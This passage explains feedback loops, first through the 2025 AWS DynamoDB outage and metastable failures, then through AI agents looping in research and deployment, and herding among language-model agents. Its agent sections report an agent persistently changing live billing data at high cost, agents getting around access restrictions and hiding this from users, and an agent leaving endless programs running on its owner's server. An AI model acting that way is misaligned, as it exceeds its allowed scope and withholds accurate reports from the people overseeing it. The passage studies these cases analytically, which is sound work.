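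AWS groups its data centres into regions, and the outage began in the largest, Northern Virginia. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging app Signal stopped working, British taxpayers could not reach the tax authority's website and some internet-connected mattresses became unusable. The main source for the sequence of events is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), published three days later. It gives times in Pacific Time, three hours behind Virginia.

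### Addresses, load balancers and health checks

Computers on the internet reach each other through numerical addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into these addresses. Before a program can use DynamoDB, the AWS database at the centre of the outage, it has to look up the database's address in DNS.

A load balancer distributes incoming requests among many servers. In a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard said DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, each with hundreds of servers behind it. DNS answers each lookup with the address of one load balancer, chosen at random but weighted towards those with more capacity.

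A health check is a small test that a program runs on a server at regular intervals. If the server fails the test, the program stops sending it work until it passes again. AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more separate data centres. If one zone seems to be failing, an automatic failover sends its traffic to the others.

### How the addresses disappeared

DynamoDB's load balancers change too often for people to keep the DNS records up to date. A program called the DNS Planner therefore produces a stream of plans, each listing which load balancers to use and how much traffic to send to each. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, install the plans in DNS. Each copy runs in a different zone, so the work can continue if one fails.

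DynamoDB has several names, and an Enactor updates them one at a time. Before it changes a name's records, it takes a lock that keeps the other Enactors from changing them at the same time. If another Enactor already holds the lock, it waits and tries again. On 19 October, one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell far behind the others. Howard called this very unusual.

The table shows what followed, with invented plan numbers.

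| Step | Event | Plan in use for the main name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A confirms that plan 101 is newer than plan 100 and begins to install it | 100 |
| 2 | A waits for locks while the other Enactors install newer plans | 144 |
| 3 | Enactor B finishes installing plan 145 and starts to delete very old plans | 145 |
| 4 | A gets the lock and installs plan 101 | 101 |
| 5 | B's clean-up deletes plan 101 | none |

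An Enactor checks only once, before it starts on a plan, that the plan is newer than the one in use. Enactor A's check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 4. A second check at that point would have found plan 145 in place. Before deleting plan 101, Enactor B could also have checked whether any name was using it.

Howard said the team had expected an older plan to occasionally replace a newer one. This normally does no harm, because an Enactor soon installs the next plan. Nobody had imagined a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it while it was in use.

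This time, none of the three Enactors could install the next plan. Whenever an Enactor changes the plan in use, it also updates a rollback record, which points to the previous plan in case an operator needs to go back to it. DNS accepts both changes or neither. The rollback record would have had to point to plan 101, which no longer existed. The Enactors' code could not handle this, so the whole update failed, even though the new plan was good.

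Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the spare Enactors, locks, clean-up, all-or-nothing updates and rollback record were all meant to make the system more reliable.

After the outage, AWS built a formal model of the system, a mathematical description that lets software explore the possible sequences of steps. The model showed that later changes to the original design had introduced the fault. Outside AWS, Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, recreated a simplified version of the sequence behind the outage from AWS's description, and *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on that version. Such models can show that the sequence is possible, but confirming that it happened requires AWS's logs.

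Those logs were hard to use because they ran to megabytes across three systems and included lines that engineers had added over the years for other purposes. Howard's team searched them with Amazon's AI assistant, Amazon Q. The failure it identified as the first came more than a minute after the outage had begun, so it was an effect, not the cause. This still narrowed the search enough for engineers to work out the sequence themselves.

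### Restoring the addresses by hand

At 11:48 p.m., DNS lookups of the database's main name began to return valid replies that contained no addresses. In the same minute, a network fault began to cause data loss in one of the region's zones. AWS's automatic diagnosis showed that the two problems had started together and identified the network as the possible cause, so engineers worked on that first. They realised at 12:26 a.m. that something larger was wrong, according to *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely, 2025), which is based on an account by Gavin McCullagh, an AWS engineer who took part in the response.

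McCullagh regards the network fault as a coincidence. If so, its timing also misled outside observers. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes the lost data as the first observable symptom of the wider outage.

By 12:38, engineers had traced the problem to DNS. The team responsible had received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that showed the cause. The repair was slow partly because the automation had been so dependable that nobody had ever needed to replace these records by hand. Many of the team's tools also relied on the Enactors.

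At 1:15 a.m., the engineers supplied the addresses to some of AWS's internal systems. To restore access for everyone else, they stopped the automation, deleted the broken record and created one that pointed to a surviving backup plan. All the addresses were back by 2:25. Some customers waited until 2:40 because DNS servers temporarily store answers, including empty ones.

### Leases that expired before renewal

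AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager tracks these machines and holds a lease on each one, a time-limited claim that it maintains by checking the machine's state every few minutes. Without a current lease, EC2 cannot start new virtual servers on a machine, though existing ones keep running.

The state checks depended on DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 p.m. and the leases slowly expired. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., many machines needed new leases at once. Issuing them took so long that attempts timed out before the manager finished them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS says the manager entered "congestive collapse" and could make no progress.

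A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a manager can process 10 lease requests a second, in order of arrival. If it doesn't process a request within a minute, the request fails and the machine submits a new one. The failed request stays in the queue and takes as long to process as any other. Each lease lasts five minutes, so 1,300 machines normally send about four requests a second, less than half of what the manager can handle.

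Now suppose that every lease has expired and all the machines submit a request at the same moment.

| Minutes later | Leases held, 1,000 machines | Requests in queue | Leases held, 1,300 machines | Requests in queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

With either 1,000 or 1,300 machines, the manager grants 600 leases in the first minute. With 1,000, the other 400 requests fail and take 40 seconds to clear, so the manager has 20 seconds to grant new leases before the replacement requests fail too. With 1,300, 700 requests fail and take 70 seconds to clear, and by then all the replacements have also failed. From then on, the manager works constantly and grants nothing. After five minutes, the first 600 leases begin to expire, and the requests to renew them join a queue with a three-minute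 wait.

Each failed request leads to exactly one new request, so the branching number is 1, as with the two out-of-office programs. Waiting does not end the loop, and neither does fixing whatever made the leases expire. But if someone empties the queue and then admits 500 machines at a time, each group gets its leases within 50 seconds, and all 1,300 machines have leases in just over two minutes.

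AWS does not give the real number of machines or time limits, but its engineers used much the same remedy. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, they limited incoming work and restarted some of the computers that run the manager, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every machine had a lease. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) notes that AWS had no established procedure for this failure, so the engineers had to improvise.

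### Health checks that removed working capacity

A new virtual server also needs network settings before it can communicate. When launches resumed at 5:28, Network Manager, the program that distributes these settings, had a large backlog. By 6:21 it was sending them late, so EC2 was starting servers that could not yet reach the network.

This disrupted Network Load Balancer, a service that AWS sells to customers and also uses itself. Its health-checking system put new servers into service before their settings had arrived. AWS's wording does not make clear whether these servers were running the checks or receiving them. Some checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were working. The system then removed working capacity from DNS and returned it when the next check succeeded.

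The alternating results added to the health-checking system's workload and slowed it down. According to AWS, the delays then triggered automatic failovers, which took capacity out of service in whole zones. Suppose an application receives 180 requests a second and runs in three zones that can each handle 100. It can lose one zone, because the other two then receive 90 requests each. If failover removes two zones, the last one receives 180 and cannot keep up, even if all three are healthy.

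The loop may have included more systems than AWS describes. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks led to the shutdown of some servers behind Lambda, the AWS service that runs small programs on demand. Any replacements would have needed network settings from the same backlogged queue, which could have caused more failed checks. AWS does not report whether this happened.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy capacity back into service and ended the connection errors. They left failover off until 2:09 p.m. If a zone had really failed in those four and a half hours, someone would have had to redirect its traffic by hand.

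### Eleven hours after the repair

Different problems delayed the launch of new servers at different times.

| Period | Length | Main obstacle to new servers |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min | DynamoDB had no addresses |
| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | 3 h 3 min | Leases expired before renewal |
| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | 5 h 8 min | Backlog of network settings |
| 10:36 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | 3 h 14 min | Temporary limits on requests |

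The missing addresses account for less than a fifth of the 14-hour outage. Only the three hours of failed lease renewals were clearly a self-sustaining loop. Network Manager was working through a backlog and by 10:36 was distributing settings at normal speed. Engineers then gradually lifted the request limits to avoid overloading the system again.

A few effects lasted even longer. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically replaces a server if its login credentials expire. During the outage it began replacing servers when no new ones could start, and the affected databases became unavailable. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after the addresses had come back.

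### Metastable failures

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable" for failures that outlast their trigger. The retry-driven outages described earlier and the repeated lease requests are both examples. The empty DNS record also outlasted the delay that caused it, but this was because a bad record blocked every update, not because work was piling up.

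Huang and colleagues explain the framework with three states. A stable system has enough spare capacity to recover from a temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system handles its normal load, but a large enough disturbance can push it into the metastable state, in which it is permanently overloaded and does very little useful work.

They give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the whole system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. Operators routinely accept this risk because a system with enough spare capacity to be safe would cost far more to run.

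Reducing the load is the usual remedy, and engineers used it directly in more than 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues collected. This is not always enough. In a load test at Twitter, a long queue of requests filled the memory, so the computers spent more time clearing memory and less time answering requests, which lengthened the queue. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below an earlier, healthy level, but the share of successful requests kept falling until they restarted the service. AWS's engineers also restarted machines in addition to limiting new work.

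Farahbakhsh and colleagues have tried to define the underlying fault precisely. They give each component a potential, a number that is zero when the component is in a good state and that its own actions never increase. For a server that has *Q* requests waiting and can handle *s* per time step, the potential is *Q* − *s*, or zero if *Q* is smaller than *s*. They define a metastable fault as a cycle of components in which each can raise the next one's potential or keep it from falling. In the invented queue, the manager's late work leaves machines without leases, and those machines' new requests refill the manager's queue.

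Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every metastable failure requires such a cycle. But a system with the cycle can still recover if it does the helpful work first. In the lease example, a manager that skipped expired requests would grant 10 leases a second and finish in 130 seconds.

They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform that resembles the health-check failure. A manager program monitored regular signals from its active servers. If a server stopped sending them, the manager put it to sleep and woke a spare. After several servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and failed to send their signals. The manager's sleep commands took effect at once, but the spares needed time to wake, so even fewer servers shared the load. When the spares woke, they were soon overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed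 ones had recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues' remedy changes only the timing. The manager should delay each sleep command by more than the time a spare takes to wake plus the silence the manager allows. If a spare takes 30 seconds to wake and the manager allows 10 seconds of silence, the delay must exceed 40 seconds. They prove that this version recovers, and the designer does not need to know in advance that overloaded servers miss their signals.

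Brooker praises the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thinks it overstates its novelty, since control engineers and hospital researchers, among others, have long known about such problems. Bronson and colleagues found metastable failures much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), which is hosted on Amazon's research site, presented models and simulators meant to predict when a service is vulnerable. Such tools help only if engineers apply them to the right component. AWS had no recovery procedure, which suggests that nobody had expected the lease manager to collapse in this way.

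### What AWS changed

AWS switched off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide because the same sequence could have happened in any region. DynamoDB could run without them for a while because its existing records stayed in place. According to Kazuya's transcript, engineers had fixed and validated the code by 22 October, and the automation was running again in every region by 28 October. AWS is also dividing DynamoDB into independent parts with separate DNS management, so that one bad update cannot cut off a whole region.

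AWS announced that it will limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. In the example with three zones, a limit of one zone would have kept the application running. But if two zones really did fail, the same limit would make the load balancer keep sending requests to one of the failed zones. AWS has not said what the limit will be.

AWS promised additional tests of how EC2's lease manager recovers. It also said the EC2 systems that distribute data such as network settings would limit incoming work based on how long their queues are. In the invented example, a manager that rejected new requests whenever 600 were waiting would process every request it accepted within a minute.

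These changes go beyond the DNS fault, which AWS calls the root cause of the DynamoDB failure. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* treats that fault as only the trigger and attributes the scale of the outage to deeper weaknesses. The lengths of the delays support this view. Any other event that kept the lease manager from reaching DynamoDB for a few hours could have caused the same collapse.

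### Effects on customers' own systems

AWS's summary of the October outage describes the effects on its own services one by one but hardly covers what happened inside customers' systems. According to ThousandEyes, the work customers still faced after AWS recovered included clearing queues, re-establishing connections, replacing outdated stored data and resetting circuit breakers that had cut off failing services.

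The outage affected customers at different times, depending on what they needed from AWS. The billing company Chargebee (2025) had its worst problems between 11:46 p.m. and 2:30 a.m., almost exactly when the addresses were missing. *Post-incident review for 20th October 2025* (2025), from Buildbox, a company that helps developers build and test software, reports no effect on customers at first. Buildbox's services failed only when traffic rose at the start of the US working day and the company could not add servers.

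The outage also spread to other regions and to the tools for reporting it. MongoDB's *Delayed Cluster Operations and Degraded Performance following AWS Outage* (2025) mentions delays in a second AWS region. The monitoring company Datadog could not update its public status page on time, according to its *Multiple products impacted with data delays* (2025). In *INC0145263* (2025), the data company Snowflake advised customers who had moved their work to other regions to be careful about moving it back.

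Customers' programs can also create feedback loops. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes a test in which each web request started a Lambda program that wrote to DynamoDB. When requests surged, Lambda added capacity almost immediately, but DynamoDB adjusted more slowly and rejected some writes. The Lambda programs retried them under AWS's default settings. DynamoDB needed nearly 20 minutes to stabilise, and its cost rose by about 20%.

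Repeated requests have hindered a DynamoDB recovery before. In September 2015, according to Fortune's *Amazon database glitch* (2015), AWS had to pause requests to an internal part of the database to stop servers from retrying before it could add capacity and restart the service. AWS has not published how many of the requests it limited in October 2025 were repeats from customers' programs.

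## AI agents that kept themselves or each other running

In several cases from 2025 and 2026, AI agents kept going for an hour or a whole night, or set up other programs to run forever, even though an agent can judge that another attempt is pointless and stop. The programs that prolonged the AWS outage followed fixed rules and could not make that judgement.

A language model runs only when a message from a person or another agent, a timer, or a tool's result triggers a call. An agent's loop therefore lasts only as long as something keeps triggering calls.

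### Six agents on a chat server

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of such loops in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents on the chat service Discord and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and unrestricted use of the command line. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and could shut it down. Anyone else who wrote to it was a non-owner. The looping tests involved two agents, Ash and Flux, which both ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

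OpenClaw, the open-source software the agents ran on, could call the model on a timer in two ways. A "heartbeat" prompted it every 30 minutes to work through a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The other was a cron job, which is a task scheduled for set times. Both were faulty during the study, and scheduled tasks often failed to start.

The agents rarely used the timers to give themselves further work, even when their owners told them to act independently, so people initiated most of what the agents did. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, so we can infer little from their cases about how often they do.

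### The loop that a user was driving

The looping tests grew out of a false alarm. Two agents were answering each other on Discord, and the exchange seemed endless, so their owner panicked and took Flux down. It turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. The researchers call the owner's response an overreaction.

A chat that a person keeps restarting can look like one that agents keep going by themselves. Suppose each message has a 75% chance of drawing one reply from an agent. By the formula for the size of a cascade, one human message then leads to an average of four messages, counting itself, before the exchange dies out. A person who writes again each time can keep the chat going all day. If every message is certain to draw a reply, a single human message is enough. In 100 messages, about 25 would be from the person in the first case and one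 in the second.

Counting the human messages would settle the question if the person wrote in the same channel as the agents. But someone could prompt one agent privately or by email, and the channel's transcript would then show only two agents talking to each other.

Taking Flux down could not settle the question either, because the exchange would end in both situations once one of the two agents was gone. A better test, like the one for Wikipedia's bots, is whether the agents continue when everyone else stops writing. Waiting to find out is cheap when the agents are only chatting, but would be a poor choice if each message cost several dollars.

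### Four attempts to start a real loop

The researchers then tried to create a loop on purpose. In each of the four attempts, a non-owner gave the instructions over Discord.

The first request was to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, HEARTBEAT.md, which a scheduled job had updated. It checked again at increasing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped. This was sensible, though the request had included a stopping rule.

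The second request removed that rule. The non-owner asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into HEARTBEAT.md and then monitor the file for staleness, so that every check would change the file it was checking. Ash wrote two small programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Both programs were set to repeat forever, though Ash itself did not loop.

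The user then asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash said that this would waste resources, make programs compete for the same files and be hard to shut down later. Much of this applied to the two programs that were already running, but Ash left them on and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

The request had no end date, so it was defensible to interpret it as calling for a permanent monitor. Asking first would still have been better, because the programs ran on the owner's server and the request came from someone else. Simple monitoring programs need no language model, so they probably cost very little, but without one, nothing in them could judge that the job was done.

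In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their recent projects. Flux mistook its own messages, which carried its user ID, for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with that copy. Flux misread a label that was present, whereas in the earlier case of the repricer that undercut its own offer, the identifying number was missing.

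Ash correctly wrote that Flux was reading its own messages as replies from "the other Flux", but did not intervene. Flux resolved the confusion by itself after about six minutes. Nobody had asked Ash to supervise Flux, and the stakes were low, but the same inaction would matter more if the confused agent were spending money.

In the fourth attempt, the non-owner told both agents to act as relays, each responding to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. Like a pair of autoresponders, they would send one reply per message, a branching number of 1, for as long as both followed the instruction. Starting from a question about how agents coordinate, they designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a reusable "skill". Flux also set up a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

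### Nine days or one hour

Shapira and colleagues reported in the February version of *Agents of Chaos* that the relay conversation had lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the units in which language models process text, each roughly three quarters of an English word). A later web version corrects the duration to about one hour on 8 February and gives no token count.

The account of how the loop ended also changed. The February version describes the loop in one place as still running and in another as lasting over a week before the owner intervened. According to the web version, the agents ended it themselves by stopping the scheduled jobs that relayed their messages.

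The later account is more credible because it gives a date and links to the raw logs. The original figures also don't fit a continuous loop well. Over nine days, 60,000 tokens is about 280 an hour, or roughly 200 words, and two programs that answer each other promptly would write far more. Somebody may have measured the time since the first message and assumed the conversation never stopped.

If the correction is right, the first version overstated the length of the loop by a factor of more than 200. The researchers had the logs and knew that a false loop had prompted the test. A person who sees only a chat window has much less information. Even published records can omit one of the agents in a loop. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a summary of 707 file edits in 335 sessions, charts the activity of Ash and two other agents but not Flux.

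The relay was cheap on either account. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 18 cents. The cost could be higher if the 60,000 tokens include only the messages themselves, because a model usually processes the whole conversation again before each reply. With 300 messages of 200 tokens each, that would add about 9 million tokens, or $27, though OpenClaw's compression of long conversations would reduce this.

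A test that involved no loop did more harm. A researcher sent one agent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working properly after the tenth email.

### Two shop agents that talked through the night

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an unintended loop between two AI agents at a small shop for the company's staff. The first agent, Claudius, ran the shop but gave too many discounts, so Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its manager. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel created for the two of them.

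Staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had chatted all night and drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In the excerpt that Anthropic published, Cash declares an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius answers with the "ultimate final response and conclusion". Each time one agent declared the conversation over, the other had something new to acknowledge.

Both messages also include a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes. The agents wrote that figure themselves, and it may refer to their sales campaign rather than the chat. Anthropic does not say how many messages the agents exchanged or what the conversations cost.

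Both agents ran on the same Claude model, which may help explain the drift. Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself* describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Those conversations moved towards bliss, Sanskrit and emojis. If two agents tend to drift in the same direction, each message can push the other a little further. Neither account compares such pairs with pairs of different models, so the shared model is only a plausible cause.

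Anthropic eventually stopped the night-time rambling with more forceful instructions. It reports no harm from the conversations. The shop's results improved during this phase, but Anthropic suspects this happened despite Cash, which approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it.

### An accounting agent and a failed tool

The most expensive of these cases involved one agent and its tools. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business, first reported it in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covered it in the trade press, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) summarises the details.

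A global financial company, unnamed in the report, used an agent to investigate discrepancies in its accounts. The agent could read and change the company's billing databases directly. When it came across a corrupted null value (a damaged version of the marker that databases use for missing data), the tool it called to format the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

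This was a feedback loop between an agent and its tools. Each failure became part of the model's next input, and the model's next attempt also failed. An ordinary retry program also loops, but it repeats the same request. An agent can try something different each time, which makes its attempts harder to recognise as repetition and riskier if the agent can change live data.

The published figures imply more than four calls a second at an average of about $3.33 each. That is more than the average cost of an agent's entire attempt at a task in *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), which ranged from 18 cents to $2.38 depending on the model. A call that costs several dollars would normally take longer than a quarter of a second, so the agent was probably making many calls at once, and the chain may have branched instead of repeating.

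The bill grew by more than $800 a minute, so it would have risen by over $8,000 even if someone had responded to an alarm in ten minutes. For a global financial company, $50,000 is a small loss. The disrupted transactions may have cost more, but Churchill gives no figure for them. A spending limit would have capped the bill, but it would not have protected the databases from what the agent did before reaching the limit.

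Agents commonly carry on after an error. Jha and colleagues gave agents simple tasks and simulated everyday obstacles, such as missing files and web pages that would not load. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent did something unsafe in response, such as getting around access restrictions, searching private files or emailing strangers. In half of those runs, it did not tell the user. Letting the model reason for longer did not reduce the rate.

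These figures measure unsafe persistence, which can occur without a loop. They come from tasks with a built-in obstacle and from models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

One of the trial runs set off a cascade outside the laboratory. An agent looked for a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website. It tried variations of the address, found the researcher's GitHub account and read all the text files there. One of them contained a well-known AI safety test that includes requests for help making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the billing contact received a report. The matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security. None of this came back to the agent as new input, so the cascade had no feedback loop.

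Some agent software has code that allows it to loop endlessly. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, 2026) presents a program that searches for feedback paths in which an agent can repeat costly actions without an effective limit. The program scanned 6,549 code collections for AI agents and flagged 74 possible cases. Manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, less than 1% of the collections, but the program may have missed others. The review confirmed that the code allows these loops, but they may never have occurred.

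### How these loops differ from those of autoresponders

An autoresponder without a stopping rule keeps replying indefinitely. Ash and Flux ended both the relay and the confusion about the twin, although nobody had told them when to stop. This ability to stop on their own makes agents safer than simple autoresponders in one respect, but it also makes the length of a loop hard to predict.

Suppose each message in a conversation between two agents has a fixed chance *q* of being the last. The branching number is then 1 − *q*, and the average conversation has 1/*q* messages. The share of conversations that last more than 500 messages is (1 − *q*)^500.

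| Chance that a message is the last | Average number of messages | Conversations longer than 500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | practically none |
| 1% | 100 | 0.7% |
| 0.2% | 500 | 37% |

A company with 1,000 such conversations a day and a 1% chance of stopping at each message would see about seven a day go beyond 500 messages, though a test of twenty conversations would probably include none. Real agents may do worse, because the chance of stopping may fall as a conversation goes on. In the shop agents' chats, each message seems to have made another of the same kind more likely. Shapira and colleagues cite research showing that language models can enter self-reinforcing loops that are hard to escape, and a study by Cemri and colleagues that found circular exchanges in seven systems for running groups of agents.

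Unlike an autoresponder, an agent can describe a loop correctly, yet it may still do nothing about it, as happened when Ash described its loop with Flux and the one between its own two programs. The description helps only if the agent, or a person who reads it, acts on it.

Sometimes an agent has no way to stop replying. In another test in the same study, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the Discord server. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but kept replying whenever someone new addressed it. The software gave it no way to mute incoming messages, and each one ran the model again. In the relay, by contrast, the agents could cancel the scheduled jobs that kept the conversation going. If Ash had been talking to another agent that answered every message, each announcement that it was leaving would have prompted another reply.

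Loops between AI agents are harder to spot from outside than loops between simpler programs because the agents' messages vary. Two out-of-office programs keep sending the same notices, so a simple text comparison can catch them. The messages between Ash and Flux kept changing, and someone who read any ten of them would have seen two agents working on a protocol. Ada's engineers ask the model to judge whether a conversation is making progress, but that check could miss a loop like this one, in which the agents were making progress on a project that nobody had requested.

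Unlike an autoresponder, which only sends messages, an agent can also leave new loops behind. Ash and Flux between them created two endless programs and an indefinite cron job during what looked like short tasks. In each case the agent reported success and moved on, and ending the conversation would not have removed what it had set up.

### Agents of different organisations

Ash and Flux belonged to the same laboratory, and Claudius and Cash to the same company. No runaway loop between AI agents of different organisations seems to be well documented. The closest case is the trouble at Ada between an AI agent and an ordinary out-of-office program.

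RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* retells a widely repeated story about two agents that questioned each other for 11 days in 2025 and ran up a $47,000 bill. The story rests on one engineer's account, and both agents apparently belonged to the same team.

tianpan.co's *When Both Sides of the Ticket Are Bots* (2026) explains why such loops are plausible. When two companies' support agents talk to each other, neither company controls the whole exchange, and the two have no shared definition of being stuck. If one agent hands over to a person and the other does not, that person ends up talking to a bot. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets them track a shared task but has no message meaning that one side is calling in a human and the other should do the same.

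Suppose the café from the earlier example uses an agent to complain about missing rolls, with instructions to keep asking until the bakery agrees to a refund. The bakery's agent can't agree without a photograph of the delivery, which the café doesn't have, so the two agents could keep exchanging messages indefinitely. Every message is polite and relevant, and both agents are following their instructions. Both firms might file the exchange as a long support ticket, which would look like a slow supplier to the café and a persistent customer to the bakery. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that such loops are rare.

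## Experiments on how choices, errors and cheating spread among AI agents

The relay between Ash and Flux happened once, so nobody can say how it would have gone with a different instruction or a third agent. In an experiment, researchers can start the same group of agents many times and change one condition at a time. Four such experiments published in 2026 covered song recommendations, a false statement, unsupported claims and cheating. In three of them, an early agent's behavior spread widely, but in the experiment on unsupported claims, errors mostly shrank from one agent to the next.

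### Hit songs in parallel worlds

In 2006 the Music Lab study offered people the same 48 unfamiliar songs in several parallel online markets. Each market kept its own download counts, which visitors could see in most of the markets. Different songs became hits in different markets.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for 168,480 AI agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. The agents ran on 13 models, and all agents in a population used the same model. They judged 48 newly generated songs, which the models were unlikely to know from training. Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

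For each model, the researchers ran 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts, so their choices showed how much each song appealed to that model without social influence. In eight worlds of 720 agents, the agents saw each title's current count, but the titles were in random order ("weak influence"). In eight others, the most recommended titles also came first ("strong influence"). The counts create a feedback loop, because recommendations raise a song's count and a higher count attracts more recommendations.

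The two outcome measures are based on each song's share of all recommendations in its world. Divergence compares a world with counts to the world without them. If *p* is a song's share with counts and *q* its share without them, the divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all songs. It is 0 if the counts don't change any song's share. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds of the same kind.

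Suppose there are only two songs, A and B, and each gets half the recommendations when nobody sees counts.

| A's share in world 1 | A's share in world 2 | Divergence in each world | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.37 | 0.8 |

When song A gets 90% in both worlds, the counts distort the result in the same direction each time. When it gets 90% in one world and 10% in the other, the distortion is just as large, but which song benefits depends on chance.

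In the experiment, every model diverged from its own independent choices. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as the people in Music Lab under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. The ratio is lower under strong influence because sorting the list raised divergence more among people than among the models. The models also differed widely, with GPT-5 close to the human value under strong influence and the small model Gemma 3 4B at more than eight times that value.

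Unpredictability averaged 0.0239 under strong influence and 0.0028 when agents saw no counts. Multiplying these figures by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to a different song to turn one world's results into another's. That share was about 57% under strong influence and about 7% without counts.

Much of this variation comes from the first few agents' choices. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share among the first 30 agents in a world with its share among the other 690. The table gives the correlation between the two under strong influence (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation). It also shows how closely popularity matched the songs' own appeal, measured in the world without counts. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

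| Population | Match with the songs' own appeal | Match with the first 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

In Gemma 3 4B's worlds, the choices of the first 4% of agents almost entirely determined the song ranking. The first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did in all 13 models under strong influence, and in 12 of them under weak influence. Among people, early choices were the better predictor only when the song list was sorted.

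The researchers tested whether later agents corrected an arbitrary start by splitting each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checking which half agreed better with the songs' own appeal. Among people, the later half agreed better in 15 of 16 markets. Among the models, agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. Correction might still have appeared in longer runs.

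More capable models followed the crowd less. The rank correlation between a general capability index and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence result fell just short of statistical significance. The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than any of the 13, so they may herd less on a task this simple. But Hashemi and colleagues found that lower susceptibility did not guarantee self-correction. They also warn that harder tasks, conversation between agents, and rewards for agreement could strengthen herding.

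The comparison with people is inexact because the tasks differed. People in Music Lab heard the songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked, while the agents read lyrics, always sampled four songs and made recommendations. In the weak-influence condition, people also saw a grid instead of a list. Any of these differences could explain part of the ninefold gap, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people.

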